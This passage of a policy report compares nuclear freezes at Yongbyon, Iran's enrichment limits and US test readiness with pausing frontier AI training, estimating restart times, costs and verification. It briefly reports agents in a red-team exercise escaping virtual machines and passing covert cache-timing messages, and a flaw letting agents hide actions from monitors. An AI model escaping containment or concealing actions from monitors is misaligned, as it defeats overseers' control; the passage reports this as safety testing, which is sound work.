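| Removing the inside of the reactor's cooling tower | Finished, and the tower demolished | About 6 months, or a year according to the chief engineer |
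| Removing tanks, furnaces and lathes from the fuel plant | Finished | About 6–12 months |
| Taking 8,000 used fuel rods out of the reactor | 6,400 removed | Weeks to a year, depending on the supply of new fuel |
| Bending or selling the unused fuel rods | Not agreed | Several more months if bent, about a year if sold |
| Removing the machinery that moves the control rods | Not started, because the fuel had to come out first | No separate estimate |

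Crews can do several repairs at once, so the restart time depends mainly on the longest repair, not the total. This made the number of completed disabling steps a poor measure of progress. In February 2008 North Korea had finished 10 of the 12 steps on its own list, yet Hecker thought it could restart everything in 6–12 months. Emptying the reactor and dealing with the unused fuel would have raised that to 12–18 months.

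New fuel was the main constraint. According to another set of Hecker's slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, North Korea could restart the reactor within weeks, even without a cooling tower, if it stopped unloading fuel while about 2,500 rods were still inside. Adding 2,000 unused rods and rebuilding the tower would take about three months. Preparing a full load from fuel made for one of the larger reactors would take 6–12 months. If North Korea had no usable fuel left, making 8,000 new rods would take at least a year.

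North Korea also understood the value of these steps. It first unloaded 80 rods a day, which would have emptied the reactor in 100 days, but slowed to 30 a day because it thought the other countries were late in delivering what they had promised. In June 2008 it complained that it had completed 80% of the disablement but received only 36% of the promised energy aid. It never agreed to give up the unused fuel, which would have added the most time to a restart.

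Negotiators also considered disabling the facilities through neglect. According to a working paper from the United States Institute of Peace, at least one party wanted to ban maintenance because North Korea had restarted so quickly in 2003. Yongbyon officials later told Hecker that IAEA seals prevented them from maintaining the equipment, and that they would lose the ability to restart it if this went on for long. Neglect, the opposite of lay-up, costs almost nothing and lengthens the restart time every year, but nobody can say by how much.

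Safety limited what the disablement team could do at the reprocessing plant. The plant held about 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste, and treating it would require the plant's equipment. The team therefore disabled only the machinery that brought fuel in, which made this plant the quickest of the three to restore.

### The cooling tower that North Korea did not rebuild

North Korea first reversed some of this work in September 2008, during a dispute over how inspectors would verify its declaration. It asked the IAEA to remove seals from the reprocessing plant and began moving equipment out of storage. US officials still thought restoring all three facilities would take at least a year if disablement were finished, according to *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (Crail, 2008). But Hecker told Crail that the reprocessing plant would need only "a month or so" once its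 equipment was back in place.

In October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and by November the equipment was back in storage. North Korea had gained this concession by starting to undo a few weeks' worth of disablement, though the two sides had also reached a verbal understanding on verification.

The agreement collapsed in April 2009. Inspectors left on 16 April, and nine days later North Korea said it was reprocessing fuel again. It later claimed to have finished all 8,000 rods by the end of August, but no outsider could check this. Experts had expected six to eight weeks of preparation followed by three or four months of reprocessing, so the claimed four and a half months is at the fast end of their range.

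The reactor stayed off for another four years, although experts thought North Korea could restore it in 6–12 months. On 2 April 2013 the government announced that it would restart the reactor. Experts then estimated that this would take about six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*. The restart took about five months. A satellite image from 31 August showed steam rising from the turbine building, according to 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013).

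Outsiders predicted this restart. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2013) describes trenches and building work near the reactor between March and June. In June, 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, predicted that the reactor would be ready by the end of August.

North Korea demolished the reactor's cooling tower on television in June 2008, but this made little difference because engineers later connected the reactor to a pump-house on the river instead. The negotiators' estimates for the tower had assumed that North Korea would rebuild it. The negotiators might have foreseen the switch to river water, since North Korea had already built a similar reactor in Syria that used it.

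The demolition also made the reactor harder to monitor, because steam from the tower had been one of the clearest signs that it was running. Analysts began watching for warm water and steam entering the river instead. In 2014 North Korea began construction that may have been meant to hide this discharge, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014). The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2015) said the signs were consistent with the reactor operating, but the agency could not confirm this without access.

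The disablement steps covered only plutonium. In November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which gave it a second way to make material for bombs. It has kept enlarging that plant, most recently in autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Making a reactor slow to restart is therefore less useful if its owner can build another kind of plant to make bomb material.

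### Iran's one-year target

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany limited its uranium enrichment programme but did not close it. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed to concentrate the type of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%.

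The American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least one year. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb. Before the agreement, US officials thought Iran needed only two or three months. Breakout time depends on the number and quality of a country's centrifuges, how much enriched uranium it has stored and how far that uranium is already enriched. Negotiators could therefore accept more centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stockpile.

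By January 2016 Iran had reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium. It stored the rest at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under IAEA monitoring. It also sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. At Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium, workers removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete.

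The United States left the agreement in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them. It announced a new step about every two months and said it would reverse these steps if it received the promised economic benefits.

| Measure | What reversing it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving 1,044 centrifuges installed at Fordow, an underground site, without enriching uranium | Feeding uranium gas into the machines | Enrichment resumed on 9 November 2019, four days after Iran announced it |
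| Storing surplus centrifuges under seal | Reinstalling and testing them | Iran expanded enrichment with stored machines and newer models |
| Sending enriched uranium abroad | Enriching more | Iran passed the stockpile limit in July 2019 and held about 12 times the limit by November 2020 |
| Filling the Arak core vessel with concrete | Making and fitting a new core | The reactor had still not operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025 |

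The IAEA confirmed the early breaches within days, partly because Iran announced them. Iran reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. In between, it cut back the inspectors' access, so outsiders had less warning when they needed more. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

The target was that Iran, even if it rushed, would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran shortened that time over several years, and no single step looked like a rush to build a bomb. Governments that had planned to respond to a sudden breakout had to decide which of many smaller breaches was serious enough to act on.

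Arak is the best evidence here that a physically irreversible step can outlast the agreement that required it. But the concrete that Iran poured into the reactor's tubes may not have been the main reason the step lasted. Iran was redesigning the reactor with foreign help, and it already had a faster route to a bomb through uranium. In January 2019 the head of its atomic energy organisation also said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes of the same kind. Inspectors can verify that a part is unusable more easily than that its owner has no replacement.

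Some of Iran's gains after 2019 were irreversible too. Its engineers learned to operate more advanced centrifuges, so even if Iran returned to the old limits on centrifuges and uranium, it could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb faster than it could have in 2016.

### Staying ready to test

The American policy of staying ready to test grew out of an earlier halt. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and two days later it exploded a weapon. It had evidently been preparing for some time. The United States held a small underground test within about two weeks, but did not begin its own large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Since the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground, US governments have treated the ability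 to resume testing as a condition of accepting limits on it.

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. The following year President Clinton directed the weapons laboratories to remain able to test within two to three years. The Bush administration wanted to be able to test sooner, and Congress set a target of 18 months, to be reached by October 2006. The administration requested about $25 million for test readiness in the 2004 budget year. Congress later reduced the funding, and the target went back to two to three years.

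The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, has since given different times for different kinds of test:

| Purpose of the test | Official time to prepare |
|---|---|
| A simple explosion, with some normal procedures waived | 6–10 months |
| A fully instrumented test of an existing weapon | 24–36 months |
| A test to develop a new kind of weapon | About 60 months |

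A country that wanted only to send a political message could restart much sooner than one that wanted useful data. The restart time depends on what counts as a restart, as it did at the Naka chip factory.

The $25 million was less than the estimated yearly cost of laying up one Ontario reactor, but it did not cover everything that kept the country ready. The laboratories were already paying many of the same experts to maintain the weapons. Crews in Nevada also kept some of the necessary skills in use by carrying out underground experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

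Other countries would probably notice preparations for a test, such as drilling a deep shaft, and seismic stations would detect all but the smallest explosions within minutes. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests, but his energy secretary said days later that the tests planned at the time would not involve nuclear explosions. By then the halt had lasted 33 years, although the United States was openly prepared to end it.

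It helped that scientists could check old weapons with computer models and experiments instead of nuclear tests. The United States also had more test data than any other country, so it had less to gain from testing again. If either of these had been different, its readiness to resume testing might have looked much more threatening.

### Two plants that the United States stopped needing

Keeping a production plant ready to restart was harder to justify. The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, stopped enriching uranium in May 2001, leaving the United States with one operating enrichment plant. The Department of Energy paid to keep Portsmouth in cold standby, so that part of it could restart within 18–24 months if supplies ran short. Supplies held, and in 2005 the department stopped preserving the plant for restart and later began to demolish it.

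Portsmouth was insurance against a shortage of reactor fuel, so foreign governments had little reason to fear a restart. Like other insurance, the spending could be sensible even if the department never restarted the plant. But the plant's enrichment method used huge amounts of electricity, and centrifuges were already replacing it elsewhere. Portsmouth was expensive to run when it closed, and four years on standby were unlikely to make it more competitive.

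The K Reactor at Savannah River, South Carolina, restarted, but only briefly. It made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. Half of any tritium stock decays in about 12 years, so the armed forces need a fresh supply unless they keep fewer weapons. The Department of Energy shut the reactor down in 1988 over safety concerns, then spent more than $1 billion on repairs, upgrades and training.

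The reactor started again in December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved. Within weeks, a leak released tritium into the Savannah River. The reactor ran again for a short test in 1992, but the United States was dismantling thousands of weapons by then and could reuse their tritium. In 1993 the department put the reactor in cold standby, and it later closed it permanently. The department had also built a cooling tower for about $90 million. The tower never served a producing reactor, and the department demolished it in 2010.

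The department could not have been sure in 1988 that demand would collapse, but it could have reconsidered in 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to large cuts. By then it had spent most of the money and the reactor was nearly ready, which may have made stopping harder. In real-options terms, the department should have compared only the remaining cost with the value of the tritium.

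### Did these halts fail because they were reversible?

The table sets out the cases in which a rival had most reason to watch.

| What stopped | What stayed in place | Estimated restart time | What happened | How soon outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, 1994 | All the plants and the used fuel | No agreed estimate | The reactor restarted within weeks of the decision | Immediately |
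| Yongbyon, 2007 | The reactor, and removed parts in storage | 6–12 months with disablement unfinished | Reprocessing resumed in 2009, by North Korea's account, and the reactor in 2013 | At once for the 2009 decision, and months ahead for the reactor |
| Part of Iran's enrichment, 2016 | Working, idle and stored centrifuges | At least a year to make material for one bomb | Iran exceeded the limits step by step from 2019 | Within days at first, less reliably after 2021 |
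| US nuclear tests, 1992 | The test site, laboratories and experts | 2–3 years for most of the period | No nuclear explosion in at least 33 years | Not applicable |

One explanation for the failures is that North Korea and Iran could easily leave their agreements because they had kept what they needed to restart their programmes. In 2002 North Korea could answer the loss of its fuel oil by restarting a reactor within weeks. A restart that took ten years would have been a much weaker threat. In 2008 it used a partial restart as a bargaining tool, and Iran did much the same from 2019. Hecker thought North Korea's leaders had decided to give up making plutonium if the other countries kept their promises, but had kept the means to restart as a hedge.

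The other explanation is that politics ended the halts, and restart time only determined how quickly the programmes came back. North Korea's first freeze collapsed after an accusation about uranium enrichment, which the freeze had not stopped. Its second broke down amid disputes over verification, and Iran started exceeding its limits a year after the United States left the nuclear deal. The timing also fits this explanation better. North Korea waited four years after expelling inspectors to restart a reactor that experts thought it could restore within one. The United States could have resumed nuclear testing at any time after the mid-1990s but chose not to.

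Politics seems to better explain why each halt ended when it did. But its effect is hard to separate from that of reversibility, because a government that can restart its programme quickly has more to gain from threatening to leave an agreement. Even if reversibility did not cause the disputes, it may have led to restarts where the parties could have settled.

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Libya let the United States remove its enrichment equipment in 2004. Neither country restarted its programme, but this does not prove that irreversible measures work better than reversible ones. Both governments had already decided that they no longer wanted the weapons, which is probably why they accepted measures they could not easily undo. North Korea and Iran were less sure and refused to go as far. If negotiators had insisted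 in 1994 or 2015 on dismantling everything, they might have got no agreement.

These cases are better evidence about how long restarts take than about how often restartable halts fail. The experts' estimates for Yongbyon were roughly right, and where they were wrong, North Korea was usually faster. The cases also show that an agreement can fail even when other governments have ample warning. In 2002, they knew about the restart before it happened but had no response that could take effect in time. A handful of cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a failure rate, and these involve only a few governments, with North Korea accounting for two of the failures.

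## How quickly and cheaply could a paused AI project start again?

The reactor at Yongbyon could restart only once its slowest repair was finished. A paused AI project would also have to wait for its slowest part, which is probably staff or permission. The model and the AI chips can be working again within hours or days if someone has looked after them. The cost of the wait depends mostly on whether the owner may use the chips for something else.

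### What each part needs while training is stopped

A checkpoint needs storage space and protection from theft. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take up roughly 15 terabytes, because the training software keeps several numbers for each weight. At ordinary cloud prices, storing a copy costs a few thousand dollars a year, and loading it back onto the chips takes minutes or hours. The developer must also keep the data, the code and the exact versions of other software it relies on. After a few years the old software might not run on newer chips, and engineers could need weeks or months to adapt it.

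Developers have more to preserve when they pause reinforcement learning, because the model practises on simulated computers and websites. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" of saved web pages for its frontier models. A developer could store those pages along with the model. Many training tasks that rely on live websites would probably no longer work after a long halt.

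Chips tolerate being switched off fairly well, but they lose value whether or not they run. Owners replace them every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A three-year halt would use up at least half of a chip's normal working life. Some chips would also fail when the power came back, because their metal joints expand and contract as the temperature changes. The owner would need spares and time for testing.

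The newest chips need liquid cooling. Liquid left standing in pipes can corrode them or grow bacteria, so the owner has to either keep the pipes full of treated liquid or drain and dry them, as at an idle reactor. Refilling a drained system, flushing it and checking it for leaks would probably take several weeks at a large site.

The power supply is easy to maintain but hard to replace. Transformers and backup batteries need only occasional checks, but other companies would want an unused grid connection. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now".

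Engineers who know how to run very large training jobs can find new jobs quickly, and their replacements might need months to learn a developer's systems. Anthropic has limited the loss of such engineers during its current delay by reassigning staff. It has already moved dozens of engineers to security and safety, and more than 100 other employees are following, UA.News reports. It can also afford to keep them, having raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

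Existing models could do some of the work of staff who leave. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If those models kept running during a halt, restarting the project would probably take a smaller team than it would have a few years ago. Reactor operators have no equivalent, which is a reason to expect that lost expertise would delay an AI project less than it delayed Palisades.

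Contracts may require a developer to keep paying for power, rented chips and loans for years after it stops training, and lenders may want to renegotiate if the income they expected does not arrive.

### Five ways to leave the chips

The table gives estimates for a 100-megawatt data centre, the size that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled. They describe this as large but no longer big enough for frontier training, so the costs for a frontier project might be at least ten times higher. The holding costs cover electricity, maintenance, guards and the people who look after the site, but not the training staff or the chips' loss of value.

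| State | Holding cost per year | Restart time |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped, chips serving customers | None, if sales cover the running costs (inferred) | Hours to days (inferred) |
| Chips powered but idle | $40–70 million (inferred) | Hours to days (inferred) |
| Chips switched off in place | $10–25 million (inferred) | 1–3 months (inferred) |
| Chips removed and sealed | $5–15 million (inferred) | 4–9 months (inferred) |
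| Site dismantled | None (inferred) | About 2 years in the United States (sourced) |

At full load all year, such a site would use 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $70 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. Idle chips and their cooling might use a quarter as much electricity. Technicians and repairs account for most of the other costs of keeping idle chips powered. With the chips off, the owner mainly needs dry air, guards and a few caretakers, much like the owner of a chip factory in cold standby.

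Crews would need about 14 weeks to reinstall the sealed chips at a 100-megawatt site if they could install and connect ten racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, each working day. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, so a 100-megawatt site would hold nearly 50,000. At 72 chips to a rack, that is about 700 racks. After reinstalling them, crews would have to refill the cooling system and test the network that joins the chips, because a fault in one connection can slow or stop a whole training run.

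The best guide to how long it would take to rebuild a dismantled site is the time it takes to build a new one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an average US project takes 24 months to go from approval to running chips, and a German one 42 months. OpenAI had the first phase at Abilene running in 13 months, so a determined developer might beat the US average by almost a year. None of these times includes finding land or getting the first permits. A developer might also wait longer for chips if many companies were rebuilding at once.

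Switching off idle chips saves much less than the chips lose in value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that New Street Research, an investment firm, puts the yearly fall in the value of chips and servers at about seven times the cost of electricity. With a $70 million electricity bill, that comes to almost $500 million a year. An owner who switched off idle chips would still bear about nine-tenths of the combined cost of electricity and lost value. Selling the chips early in a halt could save far more, if anyone outside the halt was willing and allowed to buy them.

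The restart times also apply only if the training staff are still there. If they have left, even a site that kept its chips powered throughout the pause could need months before it trained another frontier model.

### Chips that earn money during a halt

AI chips barred from training can still run finished models for customers, which is probably the biggest difference between an AI halt and a reactor shutdown. OpenAI kept selling and working on customer products throughout its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

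Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt AI site brings in nearly $200 million a month once it is fully running, or up to $2.4 billion a year while its chips are new. Holtec expected almost half a billion dollars a year from the Palisades nuclear plant, which has eight times the capacity. A megawatt used for AI therefore earns about 40 times as much as a megawatt sold as electricity. Pausing by leaving AI chips idle would be very expensive, and no owner would choose to do so if it could use them to serve customers instead.

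To switch chips from training to running a finished model, engineers save a final checkpoint, stop the training program and divide the chips into smaller groups, each large enough to hold a copy of the model. They then load the model, test it and start sending it customers' requests. To resume training, they send new requests elsewhere, let the chips finish the answers in progress and reload the checkpoint. Engineers could probably make either switch within a day or two, though a company that has promised computing capacity to its customers may need longer to get out of those promises.

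There are limits to how much a developer can earn by moving its training chips to serving. If every frontier developer did this at once, the supply of computing time would jump and its price would fall. If only one developer halted, its customers would start to leave for newer models, which could not happen in a worldwide halt because no one would be training them.

Serving also keeps almost everything that training needs in working order. Technicians replace failed chips as they find them, the cooling system stays full, and the company keeps its grid connection and many of its engineers. Power plant operators would call this warm standby, except that customers pay for it. If warm standby makes a profit, the company has little reason to consider cold standby, a choice that otherwise depends on how long the halt is likely to last.

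Reinforcement learning is especially similar to running a model for customers, because the model attempts each task through inference, and this step often uses most of the computing. A company that serves customers already has the chips and much of the software for it. During a halt, the company could even collect and score its models' answers, leaving only the weight updates for later.

The income from serving models to customers may also pay for more chips. In Gan's model, the compute that both countries add during the halt undermines the agreement, and companies would most obviously fund that compute through sales. A halt that allows serving will cost companies much less, but they may come out of it able to train faster than when they went in.

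On the other hand, a company that gets used to the income may be slower to restart. Taking back 100 megawatts of chips for training could cost it up to $200 million a month in sales. After the Tevatron stopped, Fermilab found good uses for the machines around it and never returned them to their old use. An AI company could easily reverse its conversion, but its managers would still have to explain to investors why they were doing so.

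### The cost of a year's delay

The Carnegie study gives the clearest published estimate of what a delay costs. Its 100-megawatt US site has a lifetime value of about $10 billion, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate how much of that the owner loses if the site opens late.

| Delay in opening | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million |
| 6 months | $353 million |
| 1 year | $543 million |
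| 1.5 years | $877 million |

A year's delay costs more than $441 million, which is what doubling the price of electricity would cost over the life of the site. According to the paper, much of the relevant information is secret, and the trends in its results are more reliable than any single number.

The model covers a site that opens late, so applying it to a halt would understate the cost, for two reasons. First, the owner of a late site mostly earns its income later instead of losing it, so it loses much less than the $2.4 billion that a year's sales could bring. Second, the owner may not have bought the chips yet, because builders usually install them last. If governments ordered a working site to switch off completely for a year, its chips would age without earning anything. The owner could lose close to $2.3 billion, which is a year's sales minus the cost of the electricity saved.

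If governments stopped only training, the same site might lose very little, because it could serve customers all year. The developer would still lose whatever its next model would have earned. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer that gets computing power sooner has stronger models, which bring in customers and help its researchers build the next generation. Much of that advantage comes from being ahead of competitors, so a developer that halts alone would lose more of it than one that halts with everyone else.

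The estimate also suggests how much readiness is worth when the chips may turn out to be of no use. Keeping the chips powered costs perhaps $40 million a year more than switching them off, and lets the site restart about two months sooner. At the Carnegie rate of roughly $60 million a month for short delays, those two months are worth $120 million, so the extra spending makes sense only if the pause is likely to last less than about three years. Two months could be worth several times more if the chips were already installed, or if a rival was close.

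### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have tested only the first state in the table, and only for weeks. The next table lists the known training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, all of which were voluntary.

| Developer and scope | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Apparently by the time of the announcement |
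| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold when OpenAI announced the first pause | 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | For several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | No date known |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models | 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Planned for November, then delayed by at least six weeks | Due in January 2027 |

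OpenAI's September pause has ended. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of an offline environment. ETV Bharat reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them), and discovered that they could pass messages to each other by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long the data took to load.

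This work kept some of the chips busy. If OpenAI had left a gigawatt of chips idle for all 11 days, it would have given up roughly $700 million in sales at the prices in the Carnegie model. The real loss was probably much smaller, but OpenAI has not published a figure that would confirm this.

The August restart was more gradual. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, meaning research on making models behave as their developers intend. On 18 August, a "significant number" of jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A company can truthfully say that a pause is over while much of its research has yet to resume. Similarly, Renesas resumed production at Naka with just under a tenth of its capacity.

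Some of the restart cost also became permanent. OpenAI now runs automatic monitors alongside its models, and in August it estimated that they add about 20% to the computing needed for the inference they monitor. Anyone who resumes after a longer halt will probably face a larger increase, because new safety requirements will make the same checkpoint more expensive to run.

Permission to restart was unusually easy to get in these cases because each company decided for itself when it was ready. The process is becoming a little more formal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could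 move from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI's staff carry out these reviews, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

A restart would take longer if a government regulator had to approve it. Holtec needed almost 31 months to regain legal operating status for Palisades, and the safety permit for Japan's Tomari reactor took 12 years. The 11 days at OpenAI are best treated as the time a restart takes when nothing has decayed, nobody has left and the owner can approve the restart itself. Under a halt agreed between states, the owner probably couldn't do that.

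Anthropic's delay may show what happens when restarting depends on meeting a standard as well as reaching a date. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January. So far it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters, according to UA.News. Pretraining had not begun, so Anthropic had no half-finished run to preserve. That makes the delay more like Intel's decision to leave Fab 42 empty than like stopping a working production line.

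### What outsiders could check

Outsiders learned about most of these pauses from the companies, and often late. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training 22 days earlier, on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). There was no agreement to pause, but a rival relying on OpenAI's pause could have held back for three weeks after it ended, which is longer than the pause itself lasted.

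Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI with inside access earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using. The groups said they had not verified the repairs, so even reviewers with inside access could not yet confirm that the weaknesses were fixed, let alone whether a particular training run was on or off at a given time.

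Anthropic's delay is harder still to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares. A false statement there could bring legal trouble. Securities law gives outsiders some reason to believe a company that says it has paused, but it doesn't specify when the company must tell them it has restarted.

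Product launches also reveal little about whether training has stopped. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, but a developer may finish training a model months before releasing it. A long gap between releases might eventually suggest that training had stopped, but a rival that waited for one would find out too late. Electricity use would also have revealed little in these cases, because the chips could have kept serving customers and running security tests.

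Anthropic has added a rule that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. The chips, the staff and the model keep working during that time, so an outside observer would have to know the purpose of each research project to tell whether Anthropic was following the rule. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. UNN reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60–90 days.

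Evaluators inside the company could check more. Amodei has proposed that the law place independent evaluators in AI companies with the same access as employees, and in October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the list of jobs running on each cluster and ask engineers about any that looked like a large training run. This would be a reasonable way to confirm a pause at one company, provided the evaluator knew about all of the company's chips. A rival in another country would also have to trust the evaluator.

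## Can an AI halt be both restartable and believable?

An ideal halt would let a developer restart within days if it had permission, but take a year or more to reverse without permission. Judging a design therefore requires knowing both restart times and having some idea of what a rival can check. Most ways of stopping AI chips do badly because the two times are nearly the same.

### Cutting the power

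The crudest way to stop a data centre is to cut its electricity. Crews can open the breakers that connect it to the grid, which stops everything inside, or disconnect only some racks and leave the rest serving customers. Inspectors can then seal the breakers, watch them with cameras and read the meters.

A rival can fairly easily check that a whole site is shut down. A 100-megawatt data centre has about 700 racks, so each rack and its share of the cooling uses roughly 140 kilowatts. If the idle site needs 2 megawatts for lighting, security and dehumidifiers, a dozen racks running in secret would nearly double its electricity use. If half the racks were still serving customers, the same dozen would add only about 3%, which could pass for an ordinary change in demand. Inspectors would then need to meter every rack that was supposed to be off and check the site's own generators.

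*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two ways of confirming where AI chips are. Inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if the owners let them in, or security features on the chips could report their location remotely. A chip without power can't report anything, so a government that relied on cutting power would still need inspectors or cameras.

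Cutting power to the chips delays a cheating developer's restart almost as much as a compliant one's. The cheat could probably bring the chips back slightly faster, because it would not wait for permission or finish every safety check.

### Checking chips that keep running

If a halt barred only training, as owners would prefer, inspectors would have to tell training from inference while the chips were running. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how they might do it. Network taps copy the data that passes between machines, and the owner commits in advance to a record of what each machine computed. Inspectors choose some of these records at random, repeat the computations on computers with no outside connection, and can tell that a record is false if the results don't match it.

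Random checks can catch fairly small amounts of cheating. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures hold only if the taps record everything and nobody has tampered with them.

The equipment is not ready yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides trusted to run the checks without revealing secrets. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry jointly build a first fully verifiable data centre. Governments that wanted a halt before the equipment was ready would probably have to begin with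 inspections and power cuts.

The restart times below are the earlier estimates for a 100-megawatt site. For a compliant developer, they start once it has permission.

| How training stops | Restart time if compliant | Restart time if cheating | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips may only serve customers | Hours to days | Hours to days | Random samples of the work, once the equipment exists |
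| Power cut to some racks | 1–3 months | The same or slightly less | Meters and seals on each rack |
| Power cut to the whole site | 1–3 months | The same or slightly less | The site's meters, its heat and the seals |
| Chips removed and sealed at home | 4–9 months | The same or slightly less | The number of chips and the state of the seals |

### Bringing the chips under monitoring

None of these checks covers a chip that inspectors don't know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty by MIRI researchers that would deal with such chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and research and monitors existing AI chips. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The researchers don't expect governments to adopt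 the treaty soon, so they also describe stages leading up to it.

Most chips should be easy to find because they sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could trace many of the others through manufacturers' sales records. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

Monitoring lets a rival check much more, but it does not by itself lengthen the time a cheat would need to restart. A government could expel the inspectors from any site on its own territory, as North Korea did in 2002, and would then have a large stock of working chips in one place.

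### How Plan A would keep AI progress reversible

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released on 9 July 2026, tries to solve this problem by letting the US and China destroy each other's new data centres. In its scenario, called Plan A, the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course rather than predicting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the day of release that the project wanted a "verified slowdown" involving companies in several countries.

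Training stops completely only at first. *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes a first stage in which each country declares its compute and pauses all new training runs, probably under checks that allow only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under new rules. Companies must publish their research methods, and outsiders can follow what happens in the data centres that do research. The lasting ban is on an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress in which AI does most of the research that improves AI. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the countries pause again and use that AI to work on safety.

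In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why he prefers publishing research to relying on visiting auditors. A developer could do what it liked between monthly audits, but if logs were published as the work happened, competitors and foreign governments could spot a dangerous run almost at once. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each data centre.

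Compute keeps growing throughout, so if the agreement failed after several years, the countries would resume the race with far more chips than they had at the start. Kokotajlo wants them to go back to roughly the compute they had before, which means destroying the data centres built since.

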